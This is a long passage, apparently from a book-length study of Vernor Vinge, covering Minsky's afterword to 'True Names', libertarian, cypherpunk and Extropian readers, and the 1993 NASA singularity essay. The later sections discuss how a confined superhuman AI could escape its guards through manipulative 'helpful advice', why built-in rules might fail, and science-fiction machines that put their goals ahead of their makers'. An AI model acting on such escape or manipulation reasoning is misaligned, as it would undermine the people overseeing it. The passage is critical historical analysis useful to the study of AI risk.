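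Minsky then predicted that "the days of programming, as we know it, are numbered." People would state what they wanted in words, gestures or examples instead of writing out each step of a process, and "immense, intelligent, intention-understanding programs" would write the code. He saw evidence in "True Names" that Vinge expected something similar. He was probably thinking of Erythrina's account of her career, in which she persuades the Defense Department to abandon ordinary programming languages because a missile-defense program would otherwise take a thousand years and a couple of wars. But Minsky also had other reasons for his view. By 1982 he was already contrasting languages such as BASIC, which make the programmer imagine every step, with AI programs that work from a description of the goal.

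The coding agents of 2026 fit his description quite well. A user describes a program in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs it and repairs it. Minsky wrote "not much longer" without giving a date, and it took about forty years. He also expected people to put what they knew about programming into great utility programs "once and for all". The agents instead learned it from enormous amounts of human-written code, and they still write in the kind of programming languages he wanted to leave behind.

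People still need to understand the details, because the agents make mistakes and somebody who knows how the code works has to find them.

### What could go wrong

Minsky thought programming by intention carried serious risks, starting with self-deception. People who struggle to state a goal tend to say they know what they want but can't quite express it. Minsky replied that nobody has a consistent set of wishes that only needs a better means of expression. A machine that carries out instructions perfectly will therefore still disappoint a user whose wishes conflict.

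He also warned against letting servants, programmed or not, choose how to achieve our goals. The more methods they can choose from, the more ways they have to misread the goal, perhaps even maliciously, and the owner may find out too late. His examples were Faust, the Sorcerer's Apprentice and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw".

Minsky's "ultimate risk" was that "greedy, lazy, master-minds" would design programs that make themselves more and more powerful. People would be tempted to do this for the power and to save themselves the effort of working out what they want. He thought "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples all came from science fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" protect people from themselves, the computer in *Colossus* protects them from an enemy they don't suspect,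 Arthur C. Clarke's HAL decides that the crew is inadequate to the mission, and the Mailman "has motives of its very own."

Minsky seems to have misread the Mailman. In Vinge's story, the Mailman is carrying out an assignment to protect a system, not pursuing motives of his own, which puts him in the same category as Williamson's robots or the sorcerer's broom. A careful engineer might hope to avoid a machine with strange desires by not building any desires in, but the Mailman was dangerous because of the reasonable goal his builders gave him.

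A list of stories can show what a failure might look like, but not how likely it is. Minsky did not cite Good's 1965 argument for self-improving machines. He argues briefly that a small error in a powerful system's goals is enough for it to do great harm. He does not explain how the error would survive testing or why the system's owners would not notice it in time.

Krešo Josić revisited the afterword in the University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* in June 2024 and judged that Minsky's and Vinge's warnings had become strikingly accurate. That judgment is too strong for the ultimate risk, since no program has yet taken over nearly as much of a government as the Mailman did, but the worry about letting programs choose how to reach a goal is now an everyday engineering problem.

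### Minds inside machines

Minsky next asked whether the simulated Erythrina would be a genuine extension of the old woman or a new "person-thing" that merely resembled her. He thought the answer depended on what a self is, so he turned to the theory in his forthcoming book, *The Society of Mind*. In this theory, the brain contains perhaps a hundred kinds of computers, each with its own way of representing things. They cannot read one another's signals but can call on one another for help.

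Minsky used walking as an example. To turn while walking, you first tip toward the inside of the turn and then catch yourself on the next step. Hundreds of muscles, bones and joints take part, but you are aware only of deciding to go that way. Minsky thought that people think in the same way, with consciousness choosing from menus of symbols, as if at a terminal, without seeing the machinery behind them. He saw this as the irony of "True Names", which he called "a realistic portrait of our own, real-life predicament". We use our brains the way the warlocks use computers, by casting spells on machinery we don't understand.

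Minsky concluded that life inside a computer could be very much like ordinary life, because each of us is already a process running on a machine. To people who object that they don't feel like machines, he replied that they can't know how being a machine feels unless they are one, and that even a machine needn't know it is one, just as drivers needn't know how engines work. This reply undercuts the objectors' certainty by showing that introspection can't settle the question, but it doesn't establish that people are machines.

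It also doesn't answer his question about Erythrina. A copy might have a rich mental life and still be somebody else who remembers being Debby Charteris. Vinge made the transfer gradual, so a finished duplicate never exists beside the original, which makes it easier to believe that one person continues throughout. Minsky did not discuss whether the gradual transfer makes a difference.

### Between the laboratory and the story

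Besides the Talk conversation, Vinge drew on the text game Adventure, Turing's test and the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet. Abbate adds a political source, the late-1970s dispute between the US government, which was trying to restrict strong encryption, and academics, who wanted to make it public. In 1976 the government adopted a standard with a fairly weak 56-bit key. Mr. Slippery distrusts the official encryption and uses methods that leaked out of universities over the NSA's objections, a detail that appealed to the cypherpunks.

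The story's influence on Minsky is harder to establish. His theory of mind did not come from Vinge; he and his colleague Seymour Papert traced it to their difficulties in programming a robot to build towers of blocks. He seems instead to have recognized his own theory in the novella, and he used the afterword to try out material for his book, where its passages on walking and on the brain's tiny languages reappear. But when he wrote about the dangers of AI, he took his examples of machines with the wrong goals from Vinge and other novelists rather than from technical papers.

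Minsky treated this writing as part of his work. MIT's *A Minsky Bibliography*, an annotated list of his publications, includes the afterword among papers on vision, music and the programming language Lisp, along with two unpublished chapters of *The Turing Option*, the 1992 novel he wrote with Harry Harrison. Hanson (1998) also invited him, among others, to comment on Vinge's ideas in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. AI researchers remained interested in Vinge, who lists a 2010 talk, "Species of Mind", at a conference on applications of AI. Because this contact came after the novella, it cannot explain the character of the Mailman, though it can explain the afterword.

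Abbate reads AI as both the great villain and the great hope of "True Names", which fits the ending. She also argues that the novella influenced the people who built computers and virtual worlds, though her evidence is uneven. Daniel Hillis, who invented an early massively parallel supercomputer, the Connection Machine, in 1983, recommended "True Names" in a 1992 article to readers who wanted to know what virtual worlds might be like. As Abbate acknowledges, he did not say that the story had inspired his work. The designers of Habitat, an online game that Lucasfilm created in 1985, said the story had inspired theirs, and they put Vinge's face on the game's currency. Mark Pesce, who helped create a language for three-dimensional graphics on the web, wrote that he was one of the people who had dedicated their careers to realizing Vinge's vision.

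All of these people took up the idea of the Other Plane, but Abbate names nobody who set out to build a kernel like the Mailman's. Writing some three decades after the novella, she considered self-aware programs with their own desires the only technical part of the story that seemed "nowhere near achievement".

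## Stateless societies in Vinge's fiction, and his cypherpunk and Extropian readers

Designers of virtual worlds borrowed the Other Plane from "True Names". Other readers cared more about the warlocks' quarrel with the government, and some of them went on to read Vinge's other political stories, "Conquest by Default", *The Peace War* and "The Ungoverned". Many of these readers were libertarians, who want the state to do very little. The most radical were anarcho-capitalists, who want no state at all and would leave police protection, courts and insurance to competing private firms.

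### Umpires, bobbles and private police

In "Conquest by Default" (1968), aliens with better technology than ours arrive on Earth. They have no government, and their umpires keep the peace by breaking up any organization that grows too powerful, much as an antitrust court breaks up a monopoly.

Vinge told Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, that the umpires were "magic" and that he had found them implausible even when he wrote the story. Umpires strong enough to break up every other organization are stronger than any of them, so something has to stop the umpires from becoming a government. Vinge's excuse was that aliens might have a religion of umpires that somehow worked. He had not written the story to recommend anarchy. He wanted conquerors who would treat humans much as Europeans had treated Central America, and whose culture would offend a tolerant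 twentieth-century liberal without being a dictatorship.

In *The Peace War* (1984), the ruling Peace Authority has a monopoly on a machine that can enclose anything in a "bobble", a silvery sphere that nothing can break. It came to power by bobbling the armies that could have opposed it, and it forbids research that might produce a rival weapon. It leaves much of daily life alone and keeps order through the threat of the bobble. The Tinkers, who build and trade small electronic devices, resist it. The bobble's inventor, who has been hiding from the Authority, helps them find a way to make bobbles with much less power and much more computing. A few people with good computers can then make the weapon, which ends the monopoly.

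Near the end of *The Peace War*, one of the victors, Allison Parker, says she hopes to bring back a government like that of the twentieth-century United States. The editor of Prometheus told Vinge that many people had loved the book up to that point. Vinge (1987), in *Vinge explains The Peace War ending*, replied that Parker had been an Air Force officer until a few weeks earlier by her own reckoning, and was giving a twentieth-century liberal's opinion. To such people, he wrote, anarcho-capitalism seems as unstable as democracy would have seemed to a thirteenth-century Norman. He had meant to spell out her arguments "and then step on them", and he apologized for leaving the rebuttal to a separate story. His comparison shows that people can be badly wrong about which societies will last, but not that Parker was wrong.

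The separate story was "The Ungoverned" (1985), in which the Republic of New Mexico invades Kansas, where there is no government to defeat. People in Kansas buy protection from private police firms, and the hero works for one. As Grossberg explains in *Smart self-defense in anarcho-capitalist society*, such a firm, like an insurer, has to compensate customers for damage, so it wants the war to end cheaply, and its agent tries to reason with the invaders. The New Mexicans never understand the society they have invaded, and they fatally underestimate a lone farmer who has armed himself.

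Vinge told Prometheus that he needed the invasion to provide some action, because a working anarcho-capitalist society would be quite "sedate". He had conceded in 1987 that the story was perhaps too polemical. The invaders' blunders certainly help the Kansans.

### David Friedman and Vinge's six months

Vinge grew up among liberal academics and mostly accepted their views, though a few things, such as compulsory union membership, struck him as self-contradictory. He told *Prometheus* that he met libertarians only around the 1980s. They suggested some reading, and for about six months he could think of little else, perhaps the only time he had been so absorbed by an idea. He named David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom* as a keystone.

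Friedman, an economist, argued that a market could supply law and order. Each household would pay a protection firm of its choice. When customers of two firms quarreled, the firms could fight, but fighting is expensive, and customers would leave for a firm with lower fees. The firms would therefore do better to agree in advance on a private arbitrator, and arbitrators would compete to offer rules that people wanted to live under.

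This answers the question that Vinge had dodged in 1968, when he simply stipulated that the umpires stop anyone from growing too strong. Friedman's firms keep the peace because war would ruin them. The answer works only as long as there are many firms. Two or three large ones might find it more profitable to collude, and would then effectively be a government. An invading state is also a problem, because it pays for its army with taxes and doesn't lose customers by fighting. Friedman called national defense "the hard problem", and Vinge took it up in "The Ungoverned".

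Vinge supported anarcho-capitalism but thought it much more likely to work in peaceful surroundings, with advanced technology and enough wealth that people do not live at the edge of death. His fictional Kansas has the technology, but its neighbor New Mexico is hardly peaceful.

Vinge finished "True Names" in January 1980, so he probably wrote it before his libertarian reading or just as it began. Readers who treat it as anarcho-capitalist fiction may be finding in it views that he adopted later. The libertarian magazine Reason also oversimplified *The Peace War*. Its *FBI Spied on Libertarian Sci-Fi Author Vernor Vinge In 'Espionage' Case* (2025) says that Vinge himself described the novel as a case for anarcho-capitalism, but in 1987 he was explaining why it ends with a speech for the other side.

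The same article reported on an FBI file from 1982. The bureau suspected that Vinge had been in touch with Karl Amatneek, a computer engineer who was under investigation for espionage and was involved with a group that sent technical volunteers to Sandinista Nicaragua. Vinge had briefly held a security clearance in the summer of 1981 for work with a government contractor. In January 1983, the month his Omni column appeared, the FBI wrote in a message that it had not established the relationship and asked for more time. The file covers Vinge's possible contacts and contains no information about his beliefs.

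### The Prometheus Awards

Vinge won five Prometheus Awards, four of them for works of fiction. The science fiction writer L. Neil Smith created the prize in 1979 to honor libertarian science fiction, and the Libertarian Futurist Society, which gives the winners a gold coin, revived it in 1982. According to the list in the society's *Prometheus Awards*, *Marooned in Realtime* won best novel in 1987 and *A Deepness in the Sky* won it in 2000. "The Ungoverned" entered the Hall of Fame, the category for older works, in 2004, and "True Names" followed in 2007. Vinge received a special award for lifetime achievement in 2014. *The Peace War* was a finalist in 1985, but "None of the Above" won that year.

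The award rules concern a work's themes, not its author's politics. According to File 770's *2017 Prometheus Awards*, a work must explore themes relevant to libertarianism. The Hall of Fame includes Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, about anarchists who have abolished private property, and two works by George Orwell, a socialist. Vinge's statements to Prometheus are better evidence of his politics.

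### May and the cypherpunks

The cypherpunks were programmers and activists who wanted strong encryption to protect privacy and weaken state control. Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, helped to found the group in 1992. He had read "True Names" in 1986, when he was also following the work of David Chaum, a cryptographer who had designed ways to pay under pseudonyms that nobody could link to the payer. In his essay "True Nyms and Crypto Anarchy", quoted by Abbate, May recalled realizing that one could build an anonymous and untraceable digital economy, "a cryptographically based version of Vinge's True Names". He said these ideas moved him to write a manifesto in 1988.

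May (1992) told the cypherpunks' mailing list that he had handed out *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* at the Crypto '88 conference and read it at the group's founding meeting. It opens by imitating the *Communist Manifesto*, with crypto anarchy as the specter. May predicts that people will be able to trade and make contracts without learning "the True Name, or legal identity, of the other", capitalizing "True Name" as Vinge did.

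This prediction relies on public-key encryption, in which each user has two mathematically related keys, one public and one secret. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the secret key will open it, so strangers can write to each other privately. The secret key can also sign messages. A signature proves that the same person wrote two messages without revealing who that person is, so a pseudonym can earn a reputation over time. May expected reputations to matter more than credit ratings do today. The warlocks of the Coven already live this way, having known one another for years only by their handles.

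May predicted that governments would find it much harder to tax and regulate, and that they could not stop the change. He granted that criminals would use the system too, and that it might even make assassination markets possible.

"True Names" gives less support to this confidence than May seems to have thought. The government finds Pollack without breaking his encryption, because he is a successful novelist with the talents it is looking for. Even a perfect cipher, which hides the contents of messages and, with enough care, their route, could not hide those talents.

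Abbate has a different objection, that May misread the story as anarcho-capitalist when its heroes ignore private property and power belongs to whoever has the hardware and the skill. She is right about the story. But the passage she quotes attributes "anarcho-capitalist features" to the economy built on Chaum's methods. From Vinge, May might have taken only the idea of people dealing with each other under untraceable names.

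In the entry on crypto anarchy in his *Cyphernomicon*, an enormous list of questions and answers for the cypherpunks, May named two motivations, Vinge's novella "True Names" and Ayn Rand. He also reported that David Friedman had become a convert, at least enough to give a talk called "Crypto Anarchy and the State". May's ideas had now reached Friedman, whose own book had helped make Vinge a libertarian.

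In January 1995 a list member asked where he could get "True Names", which was out of print. May (1995) suggested used bookstores and also recommended "The Ungoverned" and *The Peace War*. He added that he thought of public-key encryption as "bobbling" data, a comparison that had amused Vinge. Four days later, May told the list about a weekend party in Marin County that he and Vinge had attended. According to May, Vinge had received some of the list's posts from a friend and was "generally pleased by" the part his story had played in the group's beginnings. Vinge may have been polite to an admirer. May also noted that Vinge could easily have joined the list if he had wanted to.

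The cypherpunks are the clearest case so far of a step that needed both science and fiction. Chaum supplied the mathematics, and Vinge's story showed a society that used something like it. According to May's *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, published papers had generally kept cryptography and cyberspace apart, and mostly science fiction writers such as Vinge had combined them. May was describing his own route, though, and others in the group could have reached the same program from Chaum's papers alone.

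### The Extropians

The Extropians were a libertarian circle of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. Max O'Connor, a British philosophy student, founded the group after moving to California, and renamed himself Max More as a reminder always to improve. He and a fellow student who wrote as T. O. Morrow published the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) puts the print run at 50 copies. "Extropy" was their word for the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991 and a conference in 1994. The movement was smaller than its reputation suggested, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list, according to McClellan's *The Tomorrow People* (1995), a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*.

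*The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) lists the five principles More had settled on by the early 1990s: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. In practice this meant hoping to live indefinitely, signing up to have one's body frozen after death, and looking forward to copying one's mind into a computer. Spontaneous order was the political principle, the idea that order arises from voluntary exchange without anyone in charge. In 1991 the magazine ran an essay on Friedman's idea of privately produced law that explained how this might work. More told McClellan that private owners would look after the air and the oceans better than anyone does now. In 2000 he softened the principle to "open society", which includes the rule of law. In a poll of the email list two years later, 56% still called themselves libertarians or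 anarchists.

Vinge had given these readers stories about people who enhance their minds, and others about people who live without a state. *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a memoir More wrote after Vinge's death, lists what More read and when. He read "True Names" in 1987, the year before the magazine began, and *Marooned in Realtime* in 1989. He greatly enjoyed the "libertarian background" of *The Peace War* and "The Ungoverned", but he did not read them until 1993, so they can't have made him a libertarian. More also quotes Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, including the sentence about taking science fiction seriously, which Vinge left out.

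Vinge's view of government must also have pleased them. More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, interviewed him in 1997 and asked whether people should try to prevent the singularity. He repeated his 1993 argument that laws against it would be futile because those who abstained would lose. He also thought a crash government program to speed it up would probably not help.

On the available evidence, the Extropians admired Vinge, but he was not one of them. More describes meeting him in 1997 and at a conference, and never calls him a member. Vinge did not arrange to be frozen. More regrets not pressing him to do so, though he says Vinge knew about the option and made his choice. Vinge was also less optimistic than the Extropians' principles required. When they debated the singularity with him in 1998, several of them criticized the idea.

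### Guardians, tyrants and armed farmers

"True Names" is the hardest of the stories to read as libertarian. Its heroes need the government's passwords to win, and in the end everyone's safety depends on Erythrina's goodwill. Friedman's scheme, by contrast, is supposed to produce order because many firms compete and none can dominate.

*A Deepness in the Sky* is easier to read as libertarian. Its villains run a tyranny through total surveillance and despise traders, which Vinge described to *Prometheus* as libertarian content "in a dark and contrarian way". Vinge's example of a society that fails is more awkward for libertarians. Its hundreds of millions of citizens are well educated and know that free trade works, but they keep making their economy more efficient until a small breakdown can cause a great deal of trouble. Meanwhile, special interests slowly collect privileges, and the society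 eventually falls apart. Vinge said he did not know whether this would happen and prayed that it would not. He still thought that a libertarian scheme, as far as one was possible, offered the best chance of a pleasant and stable future.

By 2007 Vinge, unlike May, was not counting on technology to weaken the state. In *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview by Mike Godwin for Reason, he saw "an implacable government interest" in monitoring and control, and said that Hollywood, writers' unions and campaigners against vice were pushing the same way for their own reasons. His hope was economic, because modern states need millions of happy and creative people and so have an interest in giving them "the illusion of freedom". Since these people are more resourceful and even better coordinated than any government, he thought the illusion might have to become more like real freedom than any society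 had yet achieved. Reason left out the illusion when it quoted this passage in 2025, which made the remark read as simple praise for free markets.

Godwin also asked what might prevent the singularity. Vinge thought nuclear war between states was the most likely threat to human existence. If states did not destroy everyone, he expected terrorism to become such a threat eventually, and gave the extreme example of a technology that let "anyone having a bad hair day" devastate a continent. In "The Ungoverned", a farmer with enough firepower to stop an army saves his neighbors. Vinge never said he had changed his mind about the farmer, but the story works only because the farmer wants to be left alone.

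## The 1993 essay for the NASA symposium

A few months after the cypherpunks began meeting, Vinge spoke to engineers who worked on rocket engines and spacecraft power supplies. He gave them his full argument for the singularity, with a list of thirty sources.

### A hotel in Westlake, Ohio

NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland specialized in propulsion and power. Some of its staff thought that everyday engineering, which refines what already exists, left too little room for speculation, so they formed a volunteer group called Vision-21. The group held its second symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in nearby Westlake. Lewis and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), describe the symposium's purpose as stimulating thought about the science needed to explore space over the next thousand years. They list about 75 attendees, most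 of them from Lewis or its contractors.

Sheila Bailey chaired the symposium. The technical chairman was Geoffrey Landis, a physicist who worked at Lewis for the contractor Sverdrup Technology. Landis also wrote science fiction, and his story "A Walk in the Sun" had won a Hugo in 1992. He is the most likely person to have suggested Vinge, but this is a guess, since the foreword credits the whole committee with the choice. The committee wanted keynote speakers who had made major contributions in two fields, and it described Vinge as a mathematician, a computer scientist and a well-known science fiction writer. In *Vision 21 Symposium*, a call for papers on a Usenet group about virtual worlds, Chen (1992) mentioned "True Names" and *A Fire Upon the Deep* but none of Vinge's mathematics.

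Vinge's paper comes first among the featured talks. The others include Carol Stoker on remotely operated robots, which she had tested under the Antarctic ice as practice for Mars, and the roboticist Hans Moravec on machines that would eventually outdo people. The contributed papers include a plan to survey and colonize the galaxy, a proposal for a "utility fog" that could imitate any substance, Landis's own explanation of why no aliens have turned up, and a more conventional presentation on simulating rocket engines. Alongside these, a talk on the end of the human era can't have seemed especially wild. By the next day, people at Moravec's workshop were using Vinge's term and discussing whether humans would end up as the machines' pets or livestock.

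### Why progress would speed up

Vinge began with four routes to superhuman intelligence, through computers, networks, interfaces and biology, and said that having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. That reasoning is sound if the routes are independent. If each had an even chance of success, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. But Vinge noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and if those three succeeded or failed together, all four would fail one time in four.

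Vinge gave dates, 2005 to 2030, because Charles Platt, a science fiction writer and journalist, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so he named the years. The dates do more than anything else in the essay to make it look like science.

Vinge based his case for acceleration on an analogy with evolution. An animal species often adapts no faster than natural selection allows, since it can test a variation only by living with it or dying of it. Humans can imagine a course of action and reject it without trying it, and Vinge thought this let us solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. In his view, machines that ran such imagined trials at much higher speed would be as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals. He saw no reason why they would not also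 create still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last.

The analogy fits thinking better than it fits the rest of research. Some questions can be answered only by experiment, and a five-year drug trial takes five years however quickly the doctors think. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for such results, even an infinitely fast thinker would finish only ten times sooner. Vinge did not discuss this limit. A superhuman mind might choose better experiments and so need fewer of them, but that gain would come from the quality of its thinking, not its speed.

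Vinge expected warning signs before the singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. Ideas would also spread faster. When he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the general culture, and by 1993 it seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might be losing his imagination with age. He compared the approach of the singularity to the shock wave in a compressible flow. He thought the event itself would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and he imagined them protesting that all their previous models had been "catatonic" and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

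At the closing panel, Landis asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. According to the NASA transcript, Vinge replied that the word "design" might have to be weakened. People building the largest software systems were already using tools to work on partial solutions and keeping the ones that looked good, without following every step. He added that the makers of the final creature would not understand it, but that parents don't understand their children either. Moravec said that something similar had happened in robotics, where engineers once adjusted a few knobs by hand and an outer program now set several thousand. Companies train AI models in much the same way today, but with billions of knobs.

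### What could stop it

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would never happen, and tried to imagine what the signs of that would be. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued against the possibility of machine minds. Penrose thought that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce, which, if true, would be an obstacle to the singularity. Searle argued that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them, however intelligent its behavior looks. His objection matters less here, because a machine could lack understanding in his sense and still design a better machine.

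Vinge spent more time on hardware. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, in which case the machines of 1992 might be short by a factor of ten billion.

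The two minorities are closer than they seem. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a factor of a thousand would take 15 years and a factor of ten billion about 50, which puts the pessimists' date around 2042. So if the pessimists were right about neurons, the singularity would come later, but it would still come. Only an end to the growth would prevent it, and Vinge described how that might happen. Chips would become so complex that nobody could automate their design, and performance curves would level off in the early 2000s. Marc Millis of NASA Lewis had opened the proceedings by describing the same pattern, an S-shaped curve on which every technology rises and then flattens as it reaches its physical limits. Millis expected another technology to take over at that point, but in Vinge's scenario none does.

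Without a singularity, Vinge wrote, people would end up with very powerful hardware that never woke up. They would probably see the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. He took this picture from the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* had predicted something similar. He also cited the page where Stent conceded that transhuman intelligence would be enough to upset the prediction.

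### "Someone else will get them first"

Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if all the world's governments understand the threat and are "in deadly fear of it". He wrote that all advances in automation bring such strong economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

His fellow speakers seem to have taken this seriously. When Stoker asked the panel whether anyone wanted to build machines that would put people out of business, Myron Krueger, a pioneer of virtual reality, answered that there was "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". He started to say what happens if you don't get there first, but Stoker interrupted him.

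The only ban Vinge discussed is the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, where humanity has outlawed thinking machines and the ban has held for thousands of years. He mentioned it to argue that real bans would fail, but he gave no real example, although several existed by 1993.

Past bans offer mixed support for Vinge's argument that competition would defeat any attempt to forbid the technology. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a 1972 treaty banned them internationally. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program, as Vinge's argument would predict. But the Americans lost little by abstaining, since germs are a poor weapon for a country that already has nuclear ones. Bans on human cloning have held up well so far, probably because countries likewise have little to gain from clones, whereas Vinge was writing about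 a technology that everyone would want.

Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Vinge because their advantage is obvious. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, many others could build them but have not, and South Africa dismantled the few it made. Vinge could answer that the restraint began only after several powers had the bomb. He could add that limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries is a success, but the same limit on superhuman intelligence would not prevent the singularity, because one owner would be enough to bring it about.

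Slowing down is a more modest aim than stopping, and it has a better precedent. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues worldwide to hold off on certain gene-splicing experiments. Researchers largely complied, and resumed once they had agreed on safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Competitors did wait for one another, though the delay was short and little money was at stake.

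The AI industry's calls for restraint in 2026 have a similar aim. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) Amodei, who opposes a general pause, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one.

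Vinge's argument explains much of this. People who fear that AI is moving too fast keep building it, and they ask for rules that would also bind their competitors, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. But the proposals are also meant to change his main premise, that whoever holds back loses, which need not be true if rivals can check on one another. Nuclear arms control relied on satellites and seismographs for such checks, and the employees presumably asked for tools because AI has no good equivalent yet. So far these are only proposals, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has dismissed Amodei's as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

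Even if they succeeded, they would only postpone the singularity, and Vinge's "it will" has no date attached. They could refute the idea that nobody can influence when and how it comes, but he did not quite hold that. A few pages later he wrote that even the largest avalanche starts with something small, and that people still have the freedom to set the initial conditions. In 1999 Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, went further in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his book on long-term thinking. He found the prospect frightening and assumed that humanity would "dodge it or finesse it", partly by warning early and building in correctives. He did not explain how the correctives would survive the competition.

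### The prisoner who thinks a million times faster

If nobody can prevent superhuman minds, people may still be able to confine them. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, expected such minds in the near future and agreed that they were a threat. He argued that people could constrain them with rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them.

Vinge thought physical confinement would fail even against "weak superhumanity", his term for a mind like ours but faster. He asked his audience to imagine being confined at home, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of your time, he thought, you would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

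If the prisoner thinks a million times faster than its guard, it has about 347 days to prepare its next remark while the guard takes thirty seconds to answer. Ten years inside take little more than five minutes outside. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

The ratio also works against the prisoner. If the guard types forty words a minute, the prisoner receives a new word about every 17 days of its own time. It has ages to think but learns almost nothing, so its plan could easily go wrong. The guards can also switch the machine off, if they realize in time that they should. The argument still has force because they built the machine for its advice. They have wasted their money if they never act on that advice, but acting on it means judging suggestions from a mind that has had more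 than a century to prepare for every hour of theirs.

Vinge called the other kind of mind strong superhumanity, and admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living". He allowed that it might if somebody cleverly rewired the dog first. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence considered only sped-up human minds, and that strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the singularity. By this standard the prisoner in the house still has a human mind, so his argument against confinement did not require a mind that we cannot understand.

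Drexler's other safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the laws that keep Isaac Asimov's fictional robots from harming people. Vinge again objected that competition would defeat the safeguard. Rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than one without them, so people would favor the more dangerous version. This argument is weaker for buyers who have to live with the result, such as airlines, which would not want planes that ignore their pilots. But one reckless buyer might be enough to create the danger. Vinge was sorry to give up the idea. He pictured a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, who could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become such a being.

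### Worse than extinction

Vinge thought the post-human era could be "pretty bad". Humanity might become physically extinct, but he thought this might not be the most frightening possibility, and suggested considering the different ways people treat animals. Minds of about human ability would still be useful in a world of superhuman ones, to run devices or do the lower-level work inside a larger mind. These might be the nearest thing left to human beings. Some might only process signals, while others might be very like people, except for a one-sided dedication to their task that would put them "in a mental hospital in our era".

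The Mailman is a fictional mind of this kind, because he has a single assignment and pursues it without limit. In the essay, though, Vinge wants the reader to fear being such a mind as well as meeting one.

Vinge's one suggestion for protecting the weaker party was a rule he attributed to I. J. Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe in it because the benefit of following it was so hard to state. Kindness to an equal can benefit the giver because the equal can return it, but a much weaker being can't. The rule might benefit those who follow it if everyone had a superior who was watching, but the most powerful mind would have no such reason to follow it. Vinge hoped only that if humans managed to obey the rule, this would be some evidence of how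 plausible such kindness is in this universe.

### Amplifying people

Vinge then gave researchers practical advice on intelligence amplification. Besides the chess teams and brain links, he suggested pairing human intuition with computers on problems that programmers usually left to the machine. He wanted software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving them answers. He also proposed running meetings over a local network as if the group were a single "combination organism", with the members' expertise separated from their egos. He warned against trying this in politics, where the software would enforce the power of whoever wrote the rules. He thought the internet was moving fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

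Because a high-bandwidth connection to a computer is very hard to add to a fully formed brain, Vinge suggested supplying it to animal embryos while their brains are forming. In the long run, this might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". In his first story, "Bookworm, Run!", the chimpanzee Norman has a similar connection as an adult, and Vinge listed the story among his sources for direct links between brains and computers.

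Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, because people would take part in the change instead of watching it. By the end of the section he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give us more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge argued that humans evolved to see competition as deadly and that an amplified human would keep those instincts, so a being built from nothing might turn out to be much more benign. This was a change from "True Names", twelve years earlier, in which Pollack is relieved that the first amplified mind will be a woman he knows. Vinge had no evidence that a built mind would be gentle, and his own argument about competition suggests that it might not be. At the panel he said that the first successful robots would likely be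 those whose makers had a motive for making them competitive.

### The self, and the end of good and evil

In the last part of the essay, Vinge imagined the best possible outcome, in which humans become their own successors, those who prefer not to change are treated kindly, and nobody has to die. Even then, he argued, a mind of fixed capacity cannot live forever, because within a few millennia it would only repeat itself, like a loop of tape. To live forever, it has to grow, and eventually it has little in common with the person it started as. He later illustrated this idea to Kelly with the thimble of dye.

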